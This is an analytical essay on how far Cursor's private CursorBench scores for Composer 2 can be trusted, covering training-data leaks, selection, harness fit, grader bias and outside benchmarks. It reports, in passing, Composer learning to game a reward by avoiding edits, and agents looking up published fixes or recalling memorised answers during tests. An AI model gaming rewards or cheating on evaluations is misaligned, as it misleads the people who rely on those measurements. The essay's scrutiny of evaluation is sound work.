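| Selection by score | The maker builds several versions of the model and releases the one that does best on the test | A bigger drop for the maker's model than for its rivals on tasks written after the release |
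| Training in the test harness | The model has practised with the test's tools and prompts, and its rivals haven't | Running every model in a harness that none of them trained in |
| Choice of tasks and grader | The maker picks tasks its model is good at, or criteria that suit its style | Outside programmers grading the same attempts without knowing which model made them |

### Leaked data

In the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor's researchers write that CursorBench better reflects real work "while completely avoiding train-set contamination". *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* mentions only a reduced risk of contamination in its account of Cursor's earlier blog post.

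The cautious version has better support. Cursor bases its argument on where the tasks came from and doesn't mention searching the training data for them. Private code is unlikely to reach a model through the public web, but Cursor holds both the code and the training data. It describes its pretraining data only as a large mix of mostly code and hasn't said where the reinforcement learning tasks came from.

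Cursor presumably meant to keep its internal codebase out of the training data, which counts in its favour. During pretraining, the researchers kept measuring how well the model predicted that code, and they call this an evaluation. The measurement would be of little use if the model were also training on the code.

A short calculation shows how large a leak would have to be. Suppose a share s of the tasks leaked, and the model solves a leaked task with probability q instead of its usual p. The leak then adds

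100 × s(q − p) points.

If Composer 2 were no better than Opus 4.6 (p = 0.582) but solved 95 per cent of leaked tasks, the leaked share s would have to be 0.031 ÷ 0.368, or 8.4 per cent, to produce the 3.1-point lead. A leak of that size, about one task in twelve, could happen by accident without anyone noticing. To produce the whole 17.1-point gain over Composer 1.5, about a third of the test would have to leak, which would be hard to miss.

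Cursor could look for a leak by giving Composer 2 part of a task and asking it to complete the engineer's solution from memory. Cursor hasn't published such a check. Outsiders can't run one because they couldn't recognise Cursor's private code if the model reproduced it.

### Selection by score

During reinforcement learning, Cursor's researchers tracked Composer 2's results on CursorBench tasks and on a separate held-out set. They also built a system that could load the model from any training step into a copy of the current product and test it there. In their conclusion, they list "careful domain benchmarking with CursorBench" among the methods that kept training close to its target. TestingCatalog also reports that Cursor uses CursorBench-3 to inform updates to its product and models.

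CursorBench guided the development of Composer 2. Tracking a score during development introduces bias only when someone acts on it, for example by stopping training when the score peaks or keeping the data mix that scored best. Cursor hasn't said how it chose the version it released or how many candidates it compared.

Suppose Cursor had ten equally good versions, and chance moved each version's score by a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score would be on average about 1.5 points above the true value, which is about half of Composer 2's lead over Opus 4.6. The effect would be smaller if Cursor ran the tasks more times. It would also be smaller for successive versions from one training run, which are so similar that their scores tend to move together.

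If luck in the runs caused the high score, running the winning version again would bring the score back down. But a version can also win because its strengths happen to match these tasks. It will then score well on them every time, so only new tasks would reveal the match. Cursor regularly replaces tasks, which limits how closely its models can come to fit any one set.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't have the tasks, so they can't choose their own releases this way.

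Cursor also chose its base model partly by how well the candidates predicted Cursor's code. But the model it chose, Kimi K2.5, wasn't the best on that measure, so this step probably gave Composer 2 little or no advantage on CursorBench.

### Training in the test harness

Cursor documents this route more fully than the other three and presents it as a strength. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2 worked with a duplicate of Cursor's production servers, so tools such as code search behaved as they do for customers and on CursorBench. Cursor also penalised habits that annoy its users, such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. Training differed slightly from production. In some training environments, for example, Cursor checked the model's tool calls more strictly or removed certain tools.

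Cursor may also have tuned the harness to suit the model. Cursor notes that its evaluation system lets it refine the harness and the model's system prompt too. Adjusting both until Composer worked well would be normal product development.

The size of this effect on CursorBench is unknown, but it can be estimated from the public benchmarks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6 scored 2 points lower in Cursor's harness than in Anthropic's own test. If Cursor's harness lowered its CursorBench score by as much, correcting for that would cut Composer 2's lead from 3.1 points to 1.1. This estimate is rough because Anthropic may also have used a more helpful prompt.

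A better test would be to run Composer 2 and a competing model on CursorBench tasks in two harnesses, Cursor's and one that neither model was trained in. If Composer 2 led by 3 points in Cursor's harness and trailed by 1 in the other, its advantage from using Cursor's harness would be 4 points, give or take sampling error.

Someone comparing the models' general programming ability should exclude that advantage, but a Cursor subscriber should count it. VentureBeat wrote at launch that the tighter tuning may matter more than a general leaderboard to developers who mainly work in Cursor.

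### Choosing the tasks and the grader

Cursor chose Composer 2's training problems to reflect the most common uses of its product, and it draws CursorBench from real sessions in the same product, so the training and the test involve similar work. They also share some standards, while other companies trained rival models to meet their own. In training, Cursor rewarded Composer 2 for code that was correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice, and it lists code quality and efficiency among the things it evaluates.

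It isn't known whether the same grader, or the same written criteria, was used to score both the training attempts and the test. If so, Composer 2 could have learned to produce what the grader scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. For example, a grader that overrates confident summaries would train the model to write them, then overrate them again on the test.

The reference answers could introduce another bias, because they may include much code that an agent wrote during the original session. If the agent was often an earlier Composer, the reference answers will resemble Composer's style, and a grader that relies on them may favour Composer 2. If it was often Claude, Anthropic's models would benefit instead. Cursor could publish each model's share of this code from its Cursor Blame records.

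Removing easy tasks can also bias a test. If Cursor dropped tasks because Opus 4.5 could solve them, the remaining tasks would be harder for Opus 4.5 and probably for closely related models, but not necessarily for Composer. Cursor tries to keep the test hard for the best models, but it hasn't said how it decides which tasks to drop.

Digital Applied (2026), in a critique of the vendor's later results, calls the risk "structural" because one company controls the tasks, the harness and the limit on how long an agent may keep trying. That description is fair and gives a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that any of these choices helped Composer 2.

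### The Grok 4.5 leak

A leak did affect a later model, Grok 4.5, which Cursor released in July 2026. Cursor had trained it jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of the company that was about to buy Cursor. The training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data about how developers and agents work with code. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had also accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its own codebase.

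Cursor wrote that this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench and that "the exact impact is unclear". It left CursorBench out of the launch results, removed the snapshot from the data for future models and said it was working on a larger update to the test. The newsletter writer handyai, in *Model Drop*, called the missing score conspicuous. Cursor did publish a score on its CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard, where Grok 4.5 came seventh with 66.7 at high effort. An asterisk there led to the same explanation.

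How much such a snapshot helps the model depends on its date. If Cursor took it after an engineer had fixed a bug, it contains the repaired code, and the model may have memorised the fix. If the snapshot is older than the fix, the model still learns the codebase's layout, its function names and the team's coding style, which another model has to spend part of each attempt working out. Cursor hasn't published the date, so it isn't clear how many tasks fall into each group.

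A model that knows its way around should need fewer steps, and Grok 4.5 did take fewer than the models with similar scores.

| Model on CursorBench 3.2 | Score | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 67.2 | 48 | 28,320 |
| Claude Opus 5 High | 66.7 | 48 | 27,932 |
| Grok 4.5 High | 66.7 | 33 | 19,521 |
| Claude Fable 5 High | 66.5 | 48 | 43,747 |
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1 | 33 | 14,286 |

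A leak could explain this, but Composer 2.5, for which Cursor has reported no leak, also averaged 33 steps. Cursor's training may simply produce models that work in few steps.

Results on another test are just as ambiguous. According to handyai, Grok 4.5 scored 4.5 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. On CursorBench 3.2, it scored 4.4 points higher than Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. Either the leak or Grok's training on a large amount of Cursor data could explain the reversal.

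The next version of the test couldn't settle the matter either, because Cursor's CursorBench 4.0 leaderboard includes Grok 4.6 but not Grok 4.5. *Introducing Grok 4.6*, Cursor's announcement, says the new model builds on Grok 4.5 and that Grok 4.5 generated some of its training examples. If Grok 4.6 started from Grok 4.5's parameters, it could have inherited some knowledge of the codebase even though Cursor had deleted the snapshot. The announcement doesn't mention the issue.

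Grok 4.6 scored 69.9 on CursorBench 3.2, as tbreak reported, almost level with Claude Opus 5's best score of 70.0. On CursorBench 4.0, Grok 4.6's best score was 41.4 and Opus 5's was 46.6. The wider gap would fit with Grok 4.6 having had an advantage on the old tasks. But version 4.0 also added much longer jobs, and Opus 5 may be better at those.

The incident shows that a company can accidentally train a model on its own test, even when the test is private. Much of CursorBench is drawn from Cursor's codebase, which is also an obvious source of training data for a coding model. One mistake in preparing the data was enough to make the training data overlap with the test. Cursor did disclose the problem, even though this made its model look worse and outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering it.

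The problem with Grok 4.5 doesn't show that Composer 2 had the same one. Composer 2 came out about four months earlier, and Cursor trained it on a different mix of data. Only Grok 4.5 has an asterisk on the July leaderboard, while Composer 2.5, which is closer to Composer 2, has none. Still, the word "completely" in the March report is harder to accept now, because Cursor has since failed to keep its code out of a model's training data.

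### Public tests leak too

OpenAI had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a public test, before May 2026. Digital Applied's critique of CursorBench, published that month, still named it as an example of a trustworthy independent benchmark.

OpenAI had created this 500-task version of SWE-bench itself in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it in February. One was faulty grading. The company took 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

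- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded details of the implementation that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function with a particular name.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI had picked because a strong model struggled with them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. Other tasks may have faults too, so 16 per cent is a minimum.

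The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns per task to draw out anything they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Opus 4.5 also reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

A model's memory can also help it pass a faulty test. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, so a model that followed only the description would have failed. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that such a parameter had appeared around version 4.1, and added it.

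OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automated review, with a final check by a researcher, marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 249.

Agents can also find answers during a public test. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes two ways. The agent's copy of the project may contain the project's later history, including the fix, and an agent with internet access can look up the fix on GitHub. The Center hid the history and blocked GitHub to prevent both.

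Cursor ran a similar check on two public benchmarks and published how many points each model lost under stricter conditions.

| Model | Points lost on SWE-bench Pro | Points lost on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 14.1 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1 | under 1 |

Cursor's own model lost the most on SWE-bench Pro. The company didn't publish a score for Composer 2 under the stricter rules, and the model's 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual comes from the earlier set-up. If Composer 2 depended on such answers as much as Composer 2.5 did, it would have scored about 66 under the stricter rules, while Opus 4.6 would hardly have changed. That is only a possibility, since Composer 2.5 may have learned to use such answers in later training.

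A private test avoids some of these problems. An agent can't find the fix for a private codebase on GitHub, though it could still find it in the project's history if Cursor left later commits in the agent's copy. OpenAI now wants more benchmarks with privately written tasks, and CursorBench partly fits. But Cursor both writes CursorBench's tasks and grades the answers, while in GDPval, OpenAI's own example of such a test, independent experts in each field write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers.

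### Cursor's incentives

Cursor had a reason to want Composer 2 to score well, because the model makes Cursor less dependent on the companies that supply its other models. But Cursor also sells those companies' models, and an unreliable ranking would hurt customers who use it to choose a model. Cursor's own engineers use CursorBench too, and if it overstated Composer's ability, they could miss weaknesses or release an update that made the product worse.

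Cursor does publish rankings in which its rivals win. GPT-5.4 beat Composer 2 in March. On CursorBench 4.0, Composer 2.5 came 73rd out of 81 entries, many of which are the same model at different effort levels. On Cursor's CursorBench 4.1 leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Neon is first with 65.4 and Grok 4.7 is 22nd with 48.6. Cursor quoted that Grok score when it announced the model.

These rankings make it very unlikely that Cursor designs the test to make its own models win. They are weaker evidence against a small bias, because a 3-point advantage can help a model without putting it first. Second place was also a good result for Composer 2, since Cursor's main selling point was a score close to the leader's at a lower price.

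The incentives changed after March. When SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, Cursor announced that its team would "help make Grok the world's most useful AI". OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would cut off Cursor, a decision it later reversed. It explained that it didn't trust Elon Musk's businesses to respect its terms, and said it would supply no new models in the meantime. The newest OpenAI model on the CursorBench 4.1 leaderboard of 1 December was still GPT-5.6 Sol, so a Cursor customer couldn't use that table to compare Grok with OpenAI's current models.

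Cursor may need another supplier's goodwill more than OpenAI's. Brandsit's *OpenAI cuts Cursor off from its models following its acquisition by SpaceX* reports that Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell puts OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5 per cent, and that Anthropic is adding computing power for Claude in Cursor. None of this could have influenced Composer 2's score, which Cursor published months before the sale, but it matters more for anyone reading the newer leaderboards.

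### "Cursor built the test, so the score means nothing"

Written out in full, this argument has four steps:

1. Cursor wrote the tasks, ran the models and graded the results, and it sells one of the models.
2. A company in that position can favour its own model, even unintentionally.
3. So Composer 2's score is too high.
4. A score that is too high by an unknown amount tells us nothing.

The first two steps are true. The third is plausible because Composer 2 trained in the test harness, which probably helped it, but nobody has measured how much.

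The fourth step is wrong because we can estimate a likely upper limit for an error without knowing its exact size. If Composer 2 were no better than Composer 1.5 on these tasks, the test would have to favour it by about 17 points more than it favours the older model. Cursor built both models for the same product and tested them in the same harness, so much of any home advantage should cancel out. A closer fit to the test may still explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it.

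A bias towards Composer also makes GPT-5.4's 2.6-point lead over Composer 2 more convincing. The test, if anything, favoured Composer 2, so GPT-5.4's true lead may well be larger. The bias casts the most doubt on Composer 2's 3.1-point lead over Opus 4.6, which a modest harness advantage and a little selection would erase.

### "The test is private, so the score is clean"

The opposite argument is shorter:

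1. Cursor keeps the tasks private.
2. A model can't train on tasks that nobody has published.
3. A model that hasn't trained on the tasks has no unfair advantage.

The first step is nearly true. Cursor published two examples in its technical report, but only after it had finished training Composer 2. To test a rival's model, Cursor also has to send it the prompts and parts of the code, usually through the rival's servers. Whether the rival may keep this material or train on it depends on contracts that aren't public.

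The second step doesn't account for Cursor, which can train on its own code without publishing it. Grok 4.5 got its advantage this way. Every company's training data may contain the answers to a public benchmark. Keeping CursorBench private makes this much less likely for rivals, but Cursor's data can still contain the answers, so a leak into training data would mostly help Cursor's own models.

The third step fails even if nothing leaks. Cursor could keep every task secret and still train Composer in the test harness, grade it by the standards it learned in training, and release the version that scored best on the tasks. Secrecy makes these advantages harder to detect, because outsiders can't rerun the test or regrade the answers. Cursor could solve this without publishing any of its code by giving an independent auditor confidential access to the tasks, the training data and the models.

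## Comparing the score with developers' behaviour and outside tests

Without such an audit, readers can still check CursorBench scores against the behaviour of developers who use the models and against results from tests that Cursor doesn't run. Cursor has published some evidence about its users. The outside evidence on Composer 2 comes mainly from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In its tests, Composer 2 scored 12 per cent on a set of difficult programming tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the model's CursorBench score of 61.3.

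### Cursor's comparison with live use

Cursor's post of 11 March included a chart comparing models' CursorBench scores with a measure taken from people using the product. Cursor concluded that CursorBench's rankings match its users' experience of the models better than public benchmarks' rankings do. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* names nine models from the chart. Composer 2 isn't one of them, as it came out eight days after the post, so the chart is evidence about CursorBench in general and not about Composer 2's score of 61.3.

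Heloir Yan calls this the most important chart in the post. A benchmark is of little use to a buyer if its ranking doesn't predict how the models do in practice. Maintainers of public benchmarks can't easily check this because they have no product or users. Cursor deserves credit for trying, but neither commentator reports a correlation, so it's unclear how close the agreement was.

The essay estimates some values from the chart, and they give the reverse of the expected order. On the live measure, where lower is better, the estimates put Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 ahead of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They are probably unreliable, since the essay's CursorBench score for GLM-5 is 6.6 points above the one Cursor later published.

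Even a high correlation among nine models would say little about the best ones. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It equals 1 when the rankings are identical. Suppose live users put the top three models in exactly the reverse order and agreed with CursorBench about the other six. Then Σd² is 8, and ρ is still 0.93. A chart like this can show that CursorBench separates strong models from weak ones, but it can't confirm a 3-point lead over Opus 4.6.

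### What Cursor can see its users do

In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe the live measures Cursor uses when it changes its harness. Cursor runs A/B tests, giving different users different variants and comparing the results. It records simple quantities such as waiting time and the number of tokens and tool calls, and has two measures of whether the agent did a good job.

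The first is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code changes that are still in the codebase after a fixed time. If an agent writes 100 lines and the developer has replaced 30 of them a day later, the one-day rate is 70 per cent. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to another feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in a stack trace. The measure in the March chart could be something like the share of dissatisfied replies, since lower was better, but that is a guess.

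These measures catch problems that a grader can miss, such as a solution that passes every test but annoys the developer who has to maintain it. They can also mislead. A developer may keep bad code because nobody has read it closely, or delete good code because the plan changed.

Developers' choice of model can also distort the comparison. If they give GPT-5.4 their hardest bugs and use Haiku to rename variables, they will keep Haiku's changes more often. Assigning models to users at random would fix this. TestingCatalog describes Cursor's live experiments as controlled, which suggests some random assignment, but it doesn't describe this chart's data that way.

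Satisfied users may also be wrong about how much an agent helps them. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability* describes a 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, in which 16 experienced developers worked with AI, mostly using Cursor, and without it. They believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. A second round with 57 developers found no statistically significant difference. The models in the first round are long out of date, but the developers' misjudgement of their own speed is a reason to be careful with any measure of satisfaction.

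### Why agreement inside Cursor is weaker evidence

CursorBench and the live measures use the same harness. A model that handles Cursor's search tool badly will fail more CursorBench tasks and also annoy more Cursor users, so the two results will agree. That agreement is useful to a Cursor subscriber, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the model programs elsewhere.

CursorBench scores and developers' behaviour also influence each other. Anthropic reports that Cursor's team built CursorBench after noticing that public scores no longer matched developers' reception of new models, so the team presumably keeps the tasks that best match that reception. Lee Robinson said in a conference talk that A/B tests of which version users prefer inform both Cursor's evaluations and its training problems (AI Engineer, 2026). If Cursor adjusts the test in response to its users, the scores will automatically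 agree with those users to some extent.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor also trains the model on its users' reactions. Cursor serves a version to users, turns their responses into rewards, adjusts the model's parameters and runs the new version through its evaluations, including CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, this training made the agent's edits 2.28 per cent more likely to persist and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13 per cent.

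Training on a measure makes it less trustworthy as a check, because the model can learn to improve the number without doing better work. Composer once did this when part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making edits that looked risky. The share of conversations in which it edited anything fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. An agent like that could have a high Keep Rate because it would attempt only changes that were likely to be kept.

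An outside test avoids most of these connections. Its tasks aren't tuned to Cursor's users, and Cursor doesn't control which results are published.

### Outsiders get the model and harness together

Cursor offers Composer only in its own products, which limits what outsiders can test. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026) notes that Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, is available in the Cursor editor and command-line tool but has no API for outside use. Composer 2 had the same restriction. An API would let testers send requests directly to the model and run it in any harness.

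The Center for AI Safety runs every model on SWE-Bench Pro in the same harness, Terminus 2, so that differences in harness don't affect the ranking. Composer can't be included in such a comparison. A tester can run both Composer 2 and Opus 4.6 in Cursor, but then Composer has the advantage of working in the harness it was trained in. The tester can also compare Composer in Cursor with Opus in Claude Code, but then both the model and the harness differ. Neither test can separate Composer's programming ability from its fit with Cursor.

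The handicap for other models in Cursor may be smaller than it sounds. OpenAI trains its models to edit files by writing patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one piece of text with another, and Cursor gives each model the format it was trained on. Heule and Katz write that an unfamiliar format leads a model to use more reasoning and make more mistakes. Cursor also writes separate prompts for different models and spends weeks on these adjustments when it gets early access to a new one. Cursor has therefore fitted its harness to rival models too, though perhaps less closely than to Composer.

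If Cursor kept retraining Composer 2 after its release, as it did with Composer 1.5, a tester in May used a slightly different model from the one that scored 61.3 in March, although both had the same name.

Finding the same CursorBench score on Epoch AI's site confirms nothing, because those figures come from Cursor.

### Composer 2 on the Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Coding Agent Index in May 2026. The index averages three benchmarks with equal weight, and each row is a combination of model, harness and effort level. On 20 May, the company published results for Composer 2.5 and compared them with those for Composer 2.

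| Benchmark | What the agent does | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA | Changes code in existing projects | 12 | 47 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Completes jobs at a command line | 64 | 66 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | Answers questions about a codebase | 69 | 72 |
| Coding Agent Index | | 48 | 62 |

Cursor reported a score of 61.7 for Composer 2 on Terminal-Bench, and an outside company, Artificial Analysis, found 64, so Cursor doesn't seem to have inflated its score. The instructions Cursor added to the prompts apparently weren't necessary for a score in the sixties. However, Artificial Analysis may have used only part of the test. Its notes on a later version mention "covering the full 89-task set" as if that were a change.

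Composer 2 does less well on the index as a whole. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 scored 65 in Codex, both at very high effort, and Composer 2 was about 17 or 18 points behind. Those models came out after Composer 2, so the gap overstates how far behind it was in March. Still, two months after Cursor called Composer 2 "frontier-level", Artificial Analysis wrote that Composer 2.5 had joined the leading coding models, and that it hadn't been clear whether earlier Composer models were among them.

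Almost all of Composer 2.5's improvement over Composer 2 in the average score came from one benchmark. Composer 2.5 gained 35 points on SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, but only 2 and 3 points on the other two benchmarks. Without the hard tasks, Composer 2 would have seemed nearly as good as its successor.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that until July the company gave partial credit on SWE-Atlas-QnA, the question-answering test. Its 124 questions have about ten criteria each on average. An answer that met nine out of ten used to earn most of the marks, but now earns none because it must meet every criterion. Composer 2's score of 69 therefore doesn't mean that it answered 69 per cent of the questions fully, and its score under the new rule would almost certainly be lower.

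Artificial Analysis also dropped SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA from the index in June and later replaced Terminal-Bench 2.0. The index's current version, 2.1, combines 132 tasks from FrontierCode, 66 from Terminal-Bench 4.1 and the 124 questions, with three attempts at each. Composer 2 scored 48 on the May version, so that score shouldn't be ranked with current ones.

The formula for separate tasks gives a standard error of about 3 points for a mid-range score on the current index. The index gives its 66 Terminal-Bench tasks the same total weight as its 132 FrontierCode tasks, so each Terminal-Bench task counts twice as much as a FrontierCode task.

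### How a model can score 61 and 12

Chance doesn't explain the result on the hard tasks. Even if there were only 20 of them, the 35-point gap between the two Composer models would be more than two and a half standard errors. Several other explanations are better, and more than one may be true.

The simplest is selection. As its name suggests, SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA consists of difficult tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. A model can do well on a whole benchmark and very badly on its hardest part. The drop can be steep, as results on FrontierCode, from Cursor's competitor Cognition, show. In June 2026, Cognition published scores for all 150 tasks, the hardest 100 and the hardest 50. Subtracting one set from the next gives approximate scores for each third of the test.

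| FrontierCode tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 51.8 | 37 |
| Easiest 50 | about 87 | about 79 |
| Middle 50 | about 55 | about 28 |
| Hardest 50 | 13.4 | 3.8 |

Kimi K2.6, a successor to Composer 2's base model, scores 79 on the easiest tasks and about 4 on the hardest. It trails Opus 4.8 by about 8 points on the easiest third of tasks and 27 on the middle third. Composer 2 could likewise be close to the best models on ordinary work and far behind on harder work. CursorBench may have contained more tasks that Composer 2 could solve.

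A low score on a hard subset means little without other models' scores on the same subset. Artificial Analysis described Composer 2.5's score of 47 as comparable to Opus 4.7's at maximum effort, so models of May 2026 could solve nearly half these tasks. Scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 would be more useful for judging Composer 2. If they also scored around 12, the result would fit Cursor's March table, but scores of 40 would be strong evidence that CursorBench overstated Composer 2's ability.

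Some of the tasks may also have been impossible to pass fairly, since OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. Picking the tasks that agents fail most often would include many of the broken ones. But Composer 2.5 solved 47 per cent of the tasks, so at most 53 per cent can have been impossible, unless it found the expected solutions somewhere.

Composer 2.5 may have gained points on the hard tasks by looking up published answers. When Cursor blocked access to published fixes, Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. Artificial Analysis added checks for this kind of cheating in August, after it had dropped the hard tasks. If Composer 2.5 gained 20.7 points from published answers on the hard tasks too, its score without them would be about 26, still more than twice Composer 2's 12. Composer 2 can't have gained more than 12 points that way, so its other public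 scores are less likely to have depended on looked-up answers as heavily as Composer 2.5's did.

Cursor had also worked on this weakness. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, mainly to give it harder problems. One would expect such training to produce a real improvement on hard tasks and little change on easier ones.

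For a buyer in March, the CursorBench score of 61.3 was therefore a poor guide to how well Composer 2 would handle difficult code changes like those in SWE-Bench Pro. The score could still be accurate, because the two tests differ in their tasks, prompts and graders. A team whose work resembles Cursor's might never have noticed the weakness.

### How much the harness changes outside scores

Composer 2 ran in Cursor while its closest rivals on the index ran in their makers' products, so the harness could account for part of the 17-point gap. The best way to estimate how much would be to run one model in many harnesses. Artificial Analysis has prepared such a comparison with GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, both at maximum reasoning effort and with each harness at its default or recommended settings. In late November, though, the harness section of its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* was still marked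 "Coming soon".

In other tests, the difference between a model's scores in different harnesses varies. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 scores 2.7 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, and GPT-5.5 scores 5.2 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2. *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor* (Compagna, 2026) reports the largest difference involving Cursor itself, from a test by the security company Endor Labs that checks whether an agent's code works and whether it is secure.

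| Claude Sonnet 5, July 2026 | In Cursor | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Code that works | 63.1 | 83.2 |
| Code that is also secure | 15.6 | 19.6 |

Compagna blames timeouts for almost all of the gap. The model was too slow in Cursor with this set-up, but its reasoning was no worse. The result was also an exception, because Cursor had usually done better when Endor Labs ran the same model in both products.

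A harness can therefore raise or lower a score by 3 to 20 points. The low end is about the size of Composer 2's lead over Opus 4.6 on CursorBench. The high end could account for the whole gap between Composer 2 and the leaders on the index, but that is unlikely here. Composer 2 had trained in Cursor's harness, and a general problem with the harness would also have held back Composer 2.5, which scored 62 in it.

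### FrontierCode and the standard of a mergeable change

Like CursorBench, FrontierCode comes from a company that sells a coding agent. It was also built in response to the complaint that public tests measure little besides correctness.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) supports the complaint. METR hired four maintainers of three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified to decide whether they would accept solutions that had passed the automatic tests. They would have rejected many. Their projects supply only 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so the rejection rate elsewhere may differ. But Composer 2's score of 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual also depends on unit tests, so it probably overstates how many of the model's fixes a maintainer would accept.

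For FrontierCode, more than 20 developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from accepting a change, and lesser points such as style. An agent that fails any blocker gets zero for the task. The criteria use several kinds of check:

- Ordinary unit tests show whether the new code works and whether the old code still does.
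- The agent's own tests run against the original, faulty code. They have to fail there, because a test that passes on broken code hasn't caught the problem.
- A scope check looks for changes to files or functions that the task didn't involve.
- A language model adapts the tests when a solution uses a different function name or error message, so that a harmless difference doesn't count as a failure.
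- A language model also reads the code and judges its quality.

One task shows how strict this can be. The agent has to send all of a C++ program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Some warnings run over several lines. Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The maintainer treats this as a blocker, so Opus gets zero.

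Another maintainer might have accepted that change with a comment. FrontierCode still relies on such judgements, but the person who would have to maintain the code sets them before any model takes the test. To catch grading errors, each task's author has to try to pass it with a deliberately bad solution and then write a good solution that differs from the reference. If the bad one passes or the good one fails, the author revises the criteria.

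Cognition's headline claim is that this process produces 81 per cent fewer false positives (bad solutions that the grader accepts) than SWE-Bench Pro. Elsewhere, Cognition's announcement uses the same figure for a different comparison, counting both false positives and false negatives against other leading benchmarks in general. The figure comes from Cognition's own analysis, but Cursor has published less than this about CursorBench's grader.

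### What makes a vendor's test checkable

Like Cursor, Cognition keeps its tasks private, but it lets other model makers use the evaluation. Artificial Analysis now runs the second version itself as FrontierCode-AA 2.0, using the same 132 tasks, tests and rubrics as Cognition, with GPT-6 Luna as the rubric judge.

| | CursorBench | FrontierCode |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tasks | Cursor, from its users' or engineers' sessions | Maintainers of open-source projects, with Cognition reviewing |
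| Number of tasks | Unpublished | 150 in the first version, 132 in the second |
| What an agent must do to pass | Unpublished | Meet every blocking criterion |
| Who has run it | Cursor | Cognition and Artificial Analysis |
| Can an outsider change the harness? | No | Yes, for models with an API |

As a second operator, Artificial Analysis would get different scores if Cognition had run its favourite models with more time or memory, or had picked the best of many runs. It would also notice if a result depended on the model that judged the rubrics. But it can't detect a bias in the tasks themselves. If Cognition had chosen work that suits Devin, anyone who ran the same tasks with the same criteria would reproduce Devin's advantage.

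FrontierCode-AA 2.0's scoring rule is also public, so readers can check it. An attempt that clears every blocker earns between 70 and 100 per cent, so a score of 50 means that between 50 and 71 per cent of attempts passed. Nobody can do this calculation for a CursorBench score of 50, because Cursor hasn't explained how its criteria combine into a verdict.

Artificial Analysis also publishes how often an agent failed for reasons other than poor programming. If a company's safety filter blocks an attempt, the testers repeat it up to ten times before they score it as zero. They then report the share of attempts that were blocked. If that share is 2 per cent, refusals lowered the agent's score by at most 2 points. The testers also give a zero to any attempt in which the agent looked up the original fix, and they report how many there were.

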